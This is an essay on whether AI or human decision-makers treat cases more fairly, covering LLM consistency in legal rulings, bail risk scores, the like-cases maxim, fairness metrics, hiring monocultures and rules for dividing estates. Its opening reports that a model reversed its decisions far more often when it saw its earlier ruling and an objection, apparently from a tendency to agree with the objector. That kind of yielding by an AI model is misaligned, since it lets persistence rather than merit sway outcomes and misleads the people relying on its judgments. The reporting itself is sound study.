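Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when it read only an argument against the side it had previously chosen, and in 55% when the conversation also contained its earlier decision. The argument was just as good in both cases, so the difference presumably comes from a tendency to agree with whoever is objecting. A losing party who could reply to Claude's decision would therefore have a better chance than one who made the same argument at the start. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often when its earlier decision was included, in 11% of trials rather than 17%.

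Earlier models sometimes changed their answers even when the question stayed the same. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win in 500 hard disputes based on real cases. They set the models' "temperature", which controls the randomness in word choice, to zero, but all three models still sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again. According to Posner and Saran, some models were inconsistent on up to half of the questions.

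Small changes in wording or layout can also affect a model's answers. Purushothama (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that slight changes to a prompt altered how models interpreted legal language. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested models on multiple-choice questions about law and medicine, including 1,127 on how one European Union law affects another. They changed the answer labels to Roman numerals, always put the correct answer last, or altered dates and exceptions in the legal texts that the models could consult. The models were sensitive to the formatting and relied too readily on the altered texts. Larger models tended to rely on them more, perhaps because they are better at following the material they are given. Most of the models tested were small or medium-sized, so the results may not apply to the best ones.

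More recent models still vary on simpler work. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (September 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash classified contract provisions repeatedly under the same conditions. It changed 6 of 90 labels in one set-up and 9 of 90 in another. The study also checked whether consistent answers were correct. In one pair of results, 24 and 25 of 30 questions received the same answer every time, but three and four of those answers, respectively, were wrong.

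### Why clear and close cases give different pictures

The difference between the 100% result and the split appeals comes more from the cases than from the models. Gemini 3 Pro always gave the expected answer in the car accident case, and its close successor changed its answer in 11% of the swaps.

Equally strong irrelevant influences reverse decisions far more often in close cases than in clear ones. Suppose a decision-maker gives each case a score and rules for the claimant when the score is above zero. Irrelevant influences, such as the order of the arguments or random word choice, push the score up or down by about one point, following a bell curve. If a case scores 3 on its merits, those influences will reverse the decision about once in 740 runs. If it scores 0.25, they will reverse the decision in 40% of runs, and two runs will disagree almost half the time.

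People probably decide in a similar way. In the asylum study, the previous case had the most influence on judges who granted about half their claims. The car accident case must have been clear-cut for GPT-5, while Suttle and Lillis chose appeals that were close, at least for the judges who heard them.

A case can also be close for one decision-maker and clear for another. Human judges split almost evenly under the South Dakota standard, but GPT-5 gave the same answer all 100 times. It seems to have treated a consideration that is likely to decide the case as one that always does, in effect applying a rule that the South Dakota courts never called for. If Posner and Saran are right that the standard leaves room for judgment, some of GPT-5's advantage over the judges comes from not exercising that judgment.

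Consistency on close cases is also easier to achieve with a model than with judges. If a model decides for the claimant in 60% of runs, a court could run it 101 times, with the order of the arguments chosen at random, and follow the majority. The majority would favour the claimant about 98% of the time, so a second set of 101 runs would nearly always give the same result. No court could ask 101 judges to hear every benefit appeal. However, the method would not stop the better advocate from winning, and the court should disclose the 60 to 40 split in its published decision so that the loser doesn't think the case was clear.

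How much a machine would improve consistency therefore depends on the kind of cases it decides. A benefits office that mostly handles routine claims has much more to gain than a supreme court, whose cases often reach it because lower courts disagreed. The experiments do not show whether Alfie's claim would be routine or close, but the test for his allowance is loose enough that many babies' claims could reasonably be decided either way.

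### The New York bail study

Before language models, research on AI in courts mostly concerned risk scores. A fixed formula always gives the same score for the same inputs, and nothing outside the formula can directly change the score. Researchers wanted to know whether this consistency would lead to better decisions.

The best-known evidence comes from bail in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict whether defendants would miss court or get into trouble if released before trial. The main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers solved part of this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges, as in the asylum studies. Defendants whom only lenient judges release show what some of the defendants jailed by strict judges would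 have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review reports that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole risk range instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In a simulation, following the algorithm would have reduced crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

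Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a different model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. It too made better decisions than the judges, which is the most informative result on consistency. Such a model learns what judges usually do with a certain sort of defendant, including any errors they share, and leaves out much of the variation between individual judges and days. Its success suggests that a good part of that variation was noise, and that few of the unrecorded facts behind it improved the judges' decisions.

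These were simulations on past cases, and the gains might be smaller in a working court. Judges may also have had aims that the data did not show. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan later reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Rambachan found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct, and that replacing their decisions where those errors occurred improved on them. Whether replacing every decision would be better depended on how heavily one weighs jailing people unnecessarily against releasing people who go on to offend.

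### When a judge sees the score

Courts have mostly given scores to judges as advice, which judges can ignore. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested how one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, affected decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the score for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. The judge then decided whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or require a cash payment first.

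In the first 1,891 cases, the score made almost no difference overall. The judge accepted a signed promise in 705 of 943 cases without the score and in 705 of 948 cases with it. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men it rated as risky. The formula does not use a person's sex, but it may still have widened an existing gap in how the judge treated men and women.

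Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that seeing the system's recommendations had not made the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in about 76% after seeing it. When they differed, the recommendation was usually harsher. Following it every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A language model the researchers tested as a replacement also did worse than the judge.

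This seems to contradict the New York study, but the two studies tested different tools on judges in different places. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple points formula, while Kleinberg and colleagues built a much more complex model. Both tools are consistent, but in Dane County the judge's extra information seems to have mattered more than the formula's consistency.

Although it is the most rigorous experiment, the trial also cannot show whether a shared score would narrow the gap between strict and lenient judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, a 2025 paper that reuses the trial's data, points out that a single judge handled all the cases. The paper simulates what might have happened with several judges, but the results depend on assumptions about how each judge would respond to the score.

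Recommendations can matter more elsewhere. Albright (2024) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges' reputations, because they could point to it if someone they released committed a violent crime. But judges differed in how closely they followed the advice, so the same recommendation could still lead to different decisions.

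Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest" effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing. Judges often override them, and the overrides can bring back the differences that a common score was supposed to remove. In Virginia, judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice to treat some defendants more leniently, depending on their age, marital status or employment, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the advice alone would explain. The tool's influence also declined over time, contrary to the fear that judges will defer to machines.

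In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose case files recorded aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult, which the algorithm did not use. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of whether those people would cause trouble. Removing the power to override would have prevented the good overrides as well as the bad ones.

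## Treating like cases alike, and what that leaves open

The case for machines as the fairer decision-makers usually has this shape:

1. Fairness requires like cases to receive like treatment.
2. Machines give like cases like treatment more reliably than people do.
3. Machines are therefore fairer than people.

The experiments partly support the second step. GPT-5 was steadier than federal judges on a fairly clear legal question, although good models still reversed some decisions in close appeals when the order of the arguments was swapped. But the conclusion would not follow even if the machine were perfectly consistent, because "like" means different things in the two steps. The first step is about cases that are alike in every respect that matters, while the second is about cases that are alike in the data the machine receives. The twins' forms matched, so they were alike in the second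 sense, but perhaps not in the first.

The argument also requires the machine's criterion for which cases are alike to be right, or at least no worse than the officials'. GPT-4.1 did not meet this condition in Wyoming, where it was perfectly consistent and always wrong.

### Aristotle, Hart and the criterion of likeness

Writers usually trace the maxim to Aristotle, who thought of justice as a proportion between people. Gardner (2000) explains in *The Virtue of Justice and the Character of Law* that Aristotle's just person cares about who gets what share of which goods and burdens, and on what grounds. If shares should match merit, someone with twice the merit should get twice as much. Aristotle saw that people who accept this still disagree about what counts as merit, which democrats identified with free birth and oligarchs with wealth. Gardner denies that Aristotle held any principle of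 purely formal justice.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known modern version of the maxim "treat like cases alike" in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He added "treat different cases differently" and called the maxim an "empty form" until someone settles which resemblances are relevant, because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others. Justice therefore combines a constant maxim with a criterion that varies with the subject. Hart compared justice to the word "tall", since a tall child may be the same height as a short man.

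Hart thought the criterion is easy to find when an official applies an existing law, because the law supplies it. A court applies the law of murder justly if it convicts all those, and only those, who did what the law forbids, regardless of hair colour. Australia's section 81-10 fits this description well, better than the looser test for Disability Living Allowance does. But the law cannot settle whether it is itself just. Its purpose may help, as when a law to relieve poverty makes need relevant, but Hart expected some moral disagreements to be irreconcilable.

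The second half of the maxim, treating unlike cases differently, is harder for a machine than the first. Any form with a fixed number of boxes, and any scale with eight levels, puts people who differ into the same class. Courts do this too. Schauer points out in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that a system of precedent treats different cases as alike for the sake of other goals. This can be justified, but only by those goals, because the maxim itself counts against it.

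### Whether the maxim adds anything

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen went further than Hart. He argued that the maxim means nothing without outside values to decide who is alike, and is superfluous once we have them. If Alfie needs a lot more help than other babies, the rules entitle him to the allowance whatever Arthur received, and if he does not, Arthur's award does not entitle him to it. Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* quotes Westen as saying that equality "should be banished from moral and legal discourse" as an explanation. If Westen was right, the first step of the argument for machines is empty too, and all that matters is how often a machine is correct.

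One reply is that comparing cases helps people find mistakes. From the twins' two letters, people could suspect that at least one was wrong without settling how much help was enough. But Westen could accept this reply, because it treats inconsistency only as a sign of error.

*Precedent and Fairness* (Perry, 2023) describes two people who commit the same offence, for which the correct sentence is four months. One gets four months and the other gets three. This seems unfair to the first person, although their sentence was correct. Perry concludes that if you treat one case correctly, fairness requires you to treat a like case the same way. The principle does not extend to mistakes, because executing one innocent person is no reason to execute another.

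Westen's objection returns at this point, since the principle only ever recommends the correct decision, which a court should make anyway. Perry replies that courts often do not know which decision is correct. Imagine two closed boxes, one of which contains $100. You may keep the contents of whichever you choose, and you will get a $50 bonus if you choose the right-hand box and the money is in it. The bonus pays out only when you have already picked the better box, but it is still a reason to choose the right-hand one. Similarly, a court that follows an earlier decision might be both correct and fair, while a court that departs from it can only be correct. It should follow the earlier decision if

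p(now) × C < p(then) × (C + F)

where p(now) and p(then) are the chances that its present view and the earlier decision are correct, C is the value of a correct decision, and F is the added value of a fair one. If the two chances are equal, any value of F above zero is enough. If the court is 60% likely to be right now and the earlier court was 40% likely, F has to be more than half of C.

This answer is good but narrow, because it works only for someone who already shares the intuition about the two sentences. Peters (1997) identified a stronger principle, also not a tautology, that treating one person in a certain way is itself a reason to treat an equal the same way. One wrongful refusal would then be a reason for the next, and Perry rejects the principle. Johnson and Jordan (2025) see nearly the opposite problem from Westen's. In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, they formalised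 the maxim and found that it decides far more cases than anyone would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable.

Perry's principle gives a consistent machine an advantage in one situation. Suppose two children have identical claims, and a machine and the officials it might replace each have a 70% chance of deciding that kind of claim correctly.

| | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
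|---|---|---|---|
| Two officials deciding independently | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| One consistent machine | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The expected number of mistakes is the same in both rows. The machine never produces the mixed result that Perry calls unfair, but it fails both children more than three times as often as the officials do. It is fairer in Perry's sense only because it has the same accuracy as the officials, so the argument still depends on the quality of the machine's criterion.

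### Even application of a bad rule

Hart thought that even an unjust law could be justly administered. In his example, a law bars people from public parks because of their colour, but a court convicts only those who have broken it, and only after a fair trial. David Lyons disagreed. He held that conformity to a bad law does not automatically produce even "formal" justice, and that a law does not deserve respect simply because it is law. In *Formal Justice and Judicial Precedent* (1985), he also challenged the argument that the maxim of treating like cases alike gives courts some reason to follow every precedent, however regrettable.

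Lyons seems to have the stronger argument. The careful court does some good by protecting someone who never entered the park from the further wrong of a false conviction, but it does nothing to make the exclusion fairer. A park keeper who quietly let some people in would make the law's application less even and its effects less unjust. The federal judges who avoided the Kansas cap on damages may have thought they were doing something similar. An automated system would end such exceptions, and whether that is a gain or a loss depends on whether the rule is sound.

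### A formula for likeness

Computer scientists have turned the maxim into a mathematical condition, usually called individual fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start with a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance d(x, y) between two people for the purpose of a particular decision. A distance of 0 means that they are alike in every relevant way, and 1 means that they are as different as possible. The decision procedure M gives each person a set of probabilities, such as a 90% chance of a loan and a 10% chance of a refusal. The procedure is fair if, for every pair of people,

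D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between their probabilities. One way to calculate D is to add up the differences in the probability of each outcome and halve the total. For a yes-or-no decision, this is simply the difference between the two people's chances of a yes.

Suppose Priya and Daniel apply to the same bank. They have the same income and debts, and neither has missed a payment in ten years. Daniel worked throughout that time, while Priya spent four of those years at home with her children. The bank approves people with Daniel's history 90% of the time and people with Priya's 60% of the time, so D is 0.3.

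An employment metric might define the distance d between Priya and Daniel as the share of the past ten years in which one worked and the other did not. d is then 0.4, and the difference in their chances is only 0.3, so by this metric the bank has treated them fairly. A repayment metric might use only income, debts and missed payments. Priya and Daniel are then identical, so d is 0 and any difference in their chances is unfair.

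The formula works equally well with both metrics, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The bank could argue that a career break predicts trouble with repayments, and it might be right. But it is a moral question whether the bank may act on that prediction when the break was for childcare and mothers take most such breaks. *Equal Law in an Unequal World* reports that the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon has attacked the like-cases maxim for what it offers women. Under the employment metric, Priya is sure of the same treatment as Daniel only if her working life looks like his.

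Dwork and colleagues described finding a justified metric as one of the most challenging parts of their approach, and called their method "agnostic" about whether the metric is correct. They wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects their idea to Aristotle and also says that policy-makers would find the metric hard to define. For a thousand applicants, it would have to cover 499,500 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests that a panel of experts could score a small sample of pairs, but says that no sample can guarantee fairness for every pair.

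The condition also captures only half of Hart's maxim. It limits how differently a bank may treat similar people but doesn't require it to treat different people differently, so a bank that refused everyone would pass under any metric. Dwork and colleagues therefore choose, from the procedures that meet the condition, the one that costs the lender least. This prevents pointless refusals, but the remaining choices then depend on the lender's interests.

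The condition also conflicts with repeatability. Most automated systems approve everyone above a cut-off score and refuse everyone below it. Two applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, but one has a 100% chance of approval and the other has none, so D is 1 and the system fails the condition. To pass, the system would have to raise the chance of approval gradually with the score and decide each case by a random draw. A borderline applicant might then get a different answer if the bank ran her file again.

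A bank or employer that uses a language model may never write down a metric. If a manager asks for the most "qualified" candidate, the model has to apply some meaning of the word. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that models often adopt one reading of a disputed term and present the result as neutral, so that the model's criterion replaces the manager's reasons. They also warn that different models may adopt the same reading, which matters more as more employers use them.

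### When many employers share a model

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, that chance is 10%. The average qualified applicant receives one wrongful rejection in both cases, but with the shared model, all ten employers reject the same 10% of qualified applicants. Philosophers and computer scientists call this arrangement an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy.

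Real hiring falls somewhere between these extremes. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all screened applicants through the same company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least fifty of the employer's current employees in the role from random players. The models recommended against 42% of applications on average, which usually meant that no human considered them.

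Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the average rate, the figures would have been about 3% and well under 0.1%. Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But in a simulation of people applying more widely within their usual range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

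These figures show that the rejections were correlated, not that they were mistaken. The study did not test whether the games predict good work, and some people whom every model rejected may have been unsuited to all the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compare the results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, whose rejections looked independent. But the researchers had made those applications about equally appealing, so the firms had few differences in quality to agree on. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the correlation comes from sharing a vendor.

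Language models can agree with one another even when different companies make them. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten models a job advertisement and two invented candidates, and asked each which one to interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give better answers. The share of candidates whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. That share would be about 0.1% if each model chose by coin toss, and about 50% if the models were identical, because one of the two candidates has to lose.

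Part of this agreement is desirable, because post-training also made the models better at matching candidates' skills and experience to the job. But it made them 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. After post-training, the share of candidates whom every model rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, and the differences were mainly due to age. Bone and colleagues tested fairly small models that anyone can download, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial ones.

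Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken. They trace it mainly to the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the pymetrics study, and her co-authors. If a hundred people compete for ninety jobs, ten will be left without one however the employers choose. With a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. The calculation with ten employers gives a different result because it assumes that each employer hires everyone above a fixed standard. Under that assumption, more independent judgments create more jobs.

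This is right about jobs, at least when their number is fixed, but not about many of the decisions that courts and agencies make. The number of disability allowances is not fixed, so wrongly refusing Alfie does not free a place for another child. In hiring, it also matters who the ten people are. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. They add that separate algorithms can also exclude a whole group, even if none ranks its members last. The age bias that Bone and colleagues found is far from extreme, but it points the same way in most of the models, so switching between them would not remove it.

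Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. They describe a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms each hire one person, using either their own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. In some cases each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, but the two people they hire are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. The second firm assesses the candidates afresh when it has its own ranking, but repeats any mistake the first firm made when they share one. A single system that averaged many different algorithms could avoid this, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

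A single shared error should at least be easier to find and correct than a thousand separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan make this argument for monoculture, because hiring outcomes then depend directly on one ranking that people can inspect. The pymetrics study supports them, because no researcher could have sent 939 people to 495 human recruiters and recorded every answer. A correction to a shared model also takes effect everywhere at once, whereas the gaps between asylum judges remain almost twenty years after researchers measured them.

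But someone with access still has to know what to check. Researchers at pymetrics had checked its results for all positions together and found no racial gap large enough to concern American regulators, but Bommasani and colleagues found such gaps when they checked each position separately. Robodebt used one method for everyone, and the Australian government still took years to abandon it. Uniform errors are also harder to notice because ordinary people rely on seeing similar cases treated differently, as the twins' mother could not have done if a program had refused both children.

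## Fairness as satisfying competing claims

Unlike disability allowances, goods such as a bankrupt company's assets or a single donated kidney are limited, so giving more to one person leaves less for another. The maxim of treating like cases alike does not settle how much each person should get when their cases differ. The philosopher John Broome's influential answer is that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength.

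### What a claim is

A claim in Broome's sense is a duty owed to a particular person to give that person some good, and many good reasons for giving somebody something are not claims. Wintein and Heilmann (2017), in *Dividing the indivisible*, imagine two patients, Ann and Bonny, who will both die without a kidney transplant. The only available kidney would give Ann another 25 years or Bonny another 20. The extra five years are a reason to choose Ann, but the hospital owes it to both women to save their lives, so their claims are equally strong. Needing something isn't always enough for a claim either. Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that a man who needs an onion for his dinner might have a claim on a neighbour he once helped, but hardly anyone else owes him an onion.

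Broome lists needs, rights and debts of gratitude among the sources of claims, but he has no complete theory of where claims come from. He also leaves open what people have claims to. In Piller's example, a young patient and an old one compete for scarce treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's claim is stronger, but if they have a claim to medical treatment, the two patients' claims are equal.

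For Broome, fairness is purely comparative. If people with equal claims all get the same amount, they are treated perfectly fairly, even if that amount is nothing. If Arthur and Alfie had equal claims, refusing them both would have been perfectly fair in this sense, even if both qualified. Piller accepts this kind of result. He imagines a lecturer who marks every essay by rolling dice, and argues that the lecturer wrongs the students without treating them unfairly relative to one another. He also tells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the 1968 protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser supposedly said the beating was unjust but not unfair, because the police beat everyone.

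Broome thinks refusing everybody is unacceptable, because people ought to satisfy claims. But he treats that duty as a separate part of morality, and uses the word "fairness" only for how well each person's claim is satisfied compared with other people's.

### Romeo's debts

Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, include both duties in fairness. In their main example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. The obvious solution is to pay them 10 and 30, half of each debt. But if Romeo pays them 5 and 15 and keeps 20, he still treats them equally, since each gets a quarter of what he lent. On a purely comparative view, the two divisions are equally fair. Wintein and Heilmann disagree, because Romeo owes Abram 20 whatever he owes anyone else. They call this the absolute side of fairness, and it requires Romeo to pay out all 40. Even then, Abram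 is 10 short and has some ground for complaint.

They also distinguish the amount of a claim from its strength. Romeo's debts differ in amount but are equally strong, because he promised to repay both. The reverse can also happen. Suppose two partners build something worth 20, and one worked on it one day a week while the other worked three. Each has a claim on the same 20, but the second partner's claim is three times as strong. When both amount and strength vary, the proportional formula is

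share = total to divide × (strength × amount) / (sum of strength × amount for all claimants)

This gives the less active partner 5 and her colleague 15. She has no complaint about the 15, because her claim was only to a part of the 20 that depended on her colleague's contribution.

The formula can go wrong when some claims are stronger than others. Suppose Romeo has 80, enough to repay everyone, but Abram needs his money more, which makes his claim twice as strong as Benvolio's. The formula gives Abram 32 and Benvolio 48, so Abram gets 12 more than Romeo owes him and Benvolio gets 12 less. Satisfying Abram's claim exactly twice as fully as Benvolio's is no better, because Abram would get 20 and Benvolio 30, leaving 30 unspent.

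Wintein and Heilmann therefore give absolute fairness priority, so Romeo repays both debts. Their general procedure applies the formula, pays in full anyone whose share would exceed the debt, and then reapplies the formula to the remaining people and money. If Romeo also owed Capulet 40 and still had 80, the formula would first give Abram 22.86, more than the 20 he is owed. Abram would get 20, and the formula would then give Benvolio 36 and Capulet 24 of the remaining 60.

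### Four exact ways to divide an estate

Economists have studied the same problem without assuming that proportional division is the fair solution. Suppose a man dies leaving 200 and owing 100 to Ruth, 200 to Leah and 300 to Miriam. All three debts are valid and equally strong, but they total 600. There are at least four exact rules for dividing the money.

| Rule | Ruth (claim 100) | Leah (claim 200) | Miriam (claim 300) |
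|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33⅓ | 66⅔ | 100 |
| Equal awards | 66⅔ | 66⅔ | 66⅔ |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Talmudic | 50 | 75 | 75 |

Proportional division pays the same fraction of every debt, which here is 200/600, or a third.

Equal awards gives everyone the same sum, except that nobody gets more than her claim. A third of 200 is 66⅔, less than even Ruth's claim, so the limit makes no difference here. If the estate were 400, Ruth would get her full 100, and Leah and Miriam would get 150 each.

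The equal-losses rule divides the missing 400 instead of the available 200. An equal split would cost each woman 133⅓, but Ruth has only 100 to lose, so she loses all of it. Leah and Miriam split the remaining 300 of the loss equally, which leaves them with 50 and 150.

The last rule comes from the Babylonian Talmud, a compendium of Jewish law, which gives three examples with these same debts but no explanation. For an estate of 100, each creditor gets 33⅓. For 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, and for 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. The smallest estate seems to follow equal division and the largest proportional division, while the middle one fits neither. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* (Schecter, 2012) quotes an eleventh-century rabbi who wrote that his predecessors could not make sense of the passage. One modern scholar suspected copying errors.

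Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found a single rule behind all three examples. The rule depends on another passage in the Talmud, in which two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The first receives three-quarters and the second receives one-quarter. The person who claims half concedes the other half to her rival, so they dispute only one half and split it equally.

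Two creditors can divide money in the same way. Each concedes whatever part of it exceeds her own claim, and they split the rest. If E is the money and d₁ and d₂ are the claims, the first creditor gets

max(E − d₂, 0) + ½ [E − max(E − d₁, 0) − max(E − d₂, 0)]

where the first term is what the other creditor concedes to her and the second is her half of the disputed part.

For three or more creditors, Aumann and Maschler required every pair to divide their joint award by this principle. In the Talmud's division of 200, Ruth and Leah get 125 between them. Ruth claims only 100, so she concedes 25 to Leah, who concedes nothing. They split the other 100 equally, leaving Ruth with 50 and Leah with 75. The same calculation gives Ruth 50 and Miriam 75. Leah and Miriam get 150 between them and each claims all of it, so they get 75 each. Proportional division fails this test because it gives Ruth 33⅓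 and Leah 66⅔. Their joint award is 100 and each claims at least that much, so they should get 50 each.

Aumann and Maschler proved that exactly one division passes the test for every pair, whatever the estate and the debts. We can find it by paying out the estate a little at a time. Ruth, Leah and Miriam share the money equally until each has 50, which is half of Ruth's claim and uses 150 of the estate. Ruth's payments then pause while the others share the last 50, so they end with 75 each. With a larger estate, Leah's payments would pause at 100, half her claim, while Miriam's continued to 150, half of hers. If the estate is large enough to give everyone more than half, the same procedure divides the losses, the unpaid parts of the claims, instead of the awards.

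Aumann and Maschler first found the rule through game theory, which gives the same numbers. They assumed each group of creditors could guarantee itself whatever would be left after everyone else had been paid in full. The Talmud's division does the most for the worst-treated group, measured by how much each group receives above its guarantee.

This is a convincing explanation of the Talmud's numbers, but it doesn't show that courts should use them. Only one of the two people holding the garment can be right, whereas Ruth, Leah and Miriam are all owed their money. Some authorities have therefore thought the garment case irrelevant to debts. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, chose equal awards. Modern law often uses proportional division.

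All four rules treat equal claimants equally. If Leah and Miriam had both lent 200, each rule would give Leah as much as Miriam. A court could therefore follow any of the rules with perfect consistency, but Ruth would get anything from nothing to 66⅔ depending on which rule it chose. The results differ partly because the rules apply the maxim about like cases to different things. Schecter explains that proportional division treats every dollar of debt as equally worthy of payment, while equal division treats every creditor as equally worthy.

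### What axioms can settle

Economists compare division rules using axioms, which are exact statements of properties a good rule might have, and prove which rules satisfy them. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys this work, which also covers how people should share the cost of a public project. Some axioms don't help to choose between the four rules, because all four divide the whole estate, never give anyone more than her claim, and give equal amounts to people with equal claims.

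Other axioms do separate them. One requires a rule to give the same result whether the court divides the money or the shortfall. Proportional division and the Talmudic rule pass. Equal awards fails because, if the court uses it to divide the missing 400, the creditors lose 100, 150 and 150, which is the result of the equal-losses rule. Maimonides seems to have used both approaches. He divided estates by equal awards, but when all the bidders at an auction backed out, he made them share the seller's loss equally. Someone who prefers equal awards therefore has to explain why Ruth should think of her 66⅔ as a gain when she has lost a third of her money.

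Another axiom requires that creditors cannot gain by splitting or merging their claims. Suppose Miriam transfers 100 of her claim to each of two friends. Equal awards then divides the 200 among five people, and Miriam and her friends get 120 between them, where she would have got 66⅔ alone. Splitting her claim this way also raises her award from 75 to 120 under the Talmudic rule. Under equal losses, creditors can gain by merging. Ruth and Leah get 50 between them as separate creditors but 100 if they merge their claims into one of 300. Proportional division is the only rule that prevents gains from both splitting and merging, pays out the whole estate and treats equals equally.

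This is a good argument for dividing commercial debts proportionally, since people can easily sell them in parts. It is much weaker for medical care or disability support, because people cannot transfer part of an illness or disability to someone else.

Axioms are useful because people may find it easier to agree on a property than on a set of numbers, and a proof can show that two attractive properties conflict. For example, no rule can both follow the garment principle for every pair and prevent gains from splitting. But the proof doesn't show which property to give up. Heilmann and Wintein (2015), in *How to be fairer*, argue that even the proportional rule does not follow from a general principle of fairness. Most people may expect Broome's formula, which is a reason to consider it first but doesn't prove that it is right.

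### Goods that cannot be divided

Ann and Bonny have equal claims to one kidney, which cannot be divided. On Broome's account, the fairest option is to give it to neither, because only that satisfies their claims equally. But he thinks the value of saving a life outweighs the loss of fairness, so he recommends a lottery with equal chances, which treats the women equally in the procedure but not in the outcome.

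When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a weighted lottery. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) expresses each person's chance as the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all claims. If Ann's claim were twice as strong as Bonny's, perhaps because Bonny had damaged her own kidneys, Ann would have a 2/3 chance and Bonny 1/3.

The philosopher Brad Hooker found this highly implausible. He imagined one dose of medicine and two people: a woman who needs it to save her life and a man who needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, the weighted lottery gives the woman 999 chances in 1,000. Hooker asked how it could be right to take any risk with her life when giving her the medicine seems completely fair.

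Piller replies with a case in which the benefit is the same for both people. Two colleagues finish a job early, and one of them can go home. If one did 90% of the work, it would seem unfair for the other to win the afternoon off in a lottery. But if they did 51% and 49%, it would seem unfair to give the second colleague no chance. Piller thinks Broome's theory can accommodate both judgments, because a weighted lottery is a fair procedure that risks an unfair outcome, and someone has to weigh one against the other. This answers Hooker but gives up the formula. The lottery stops being the fairer choice somewhere between 51% and 90%, and the theory does not fix where.

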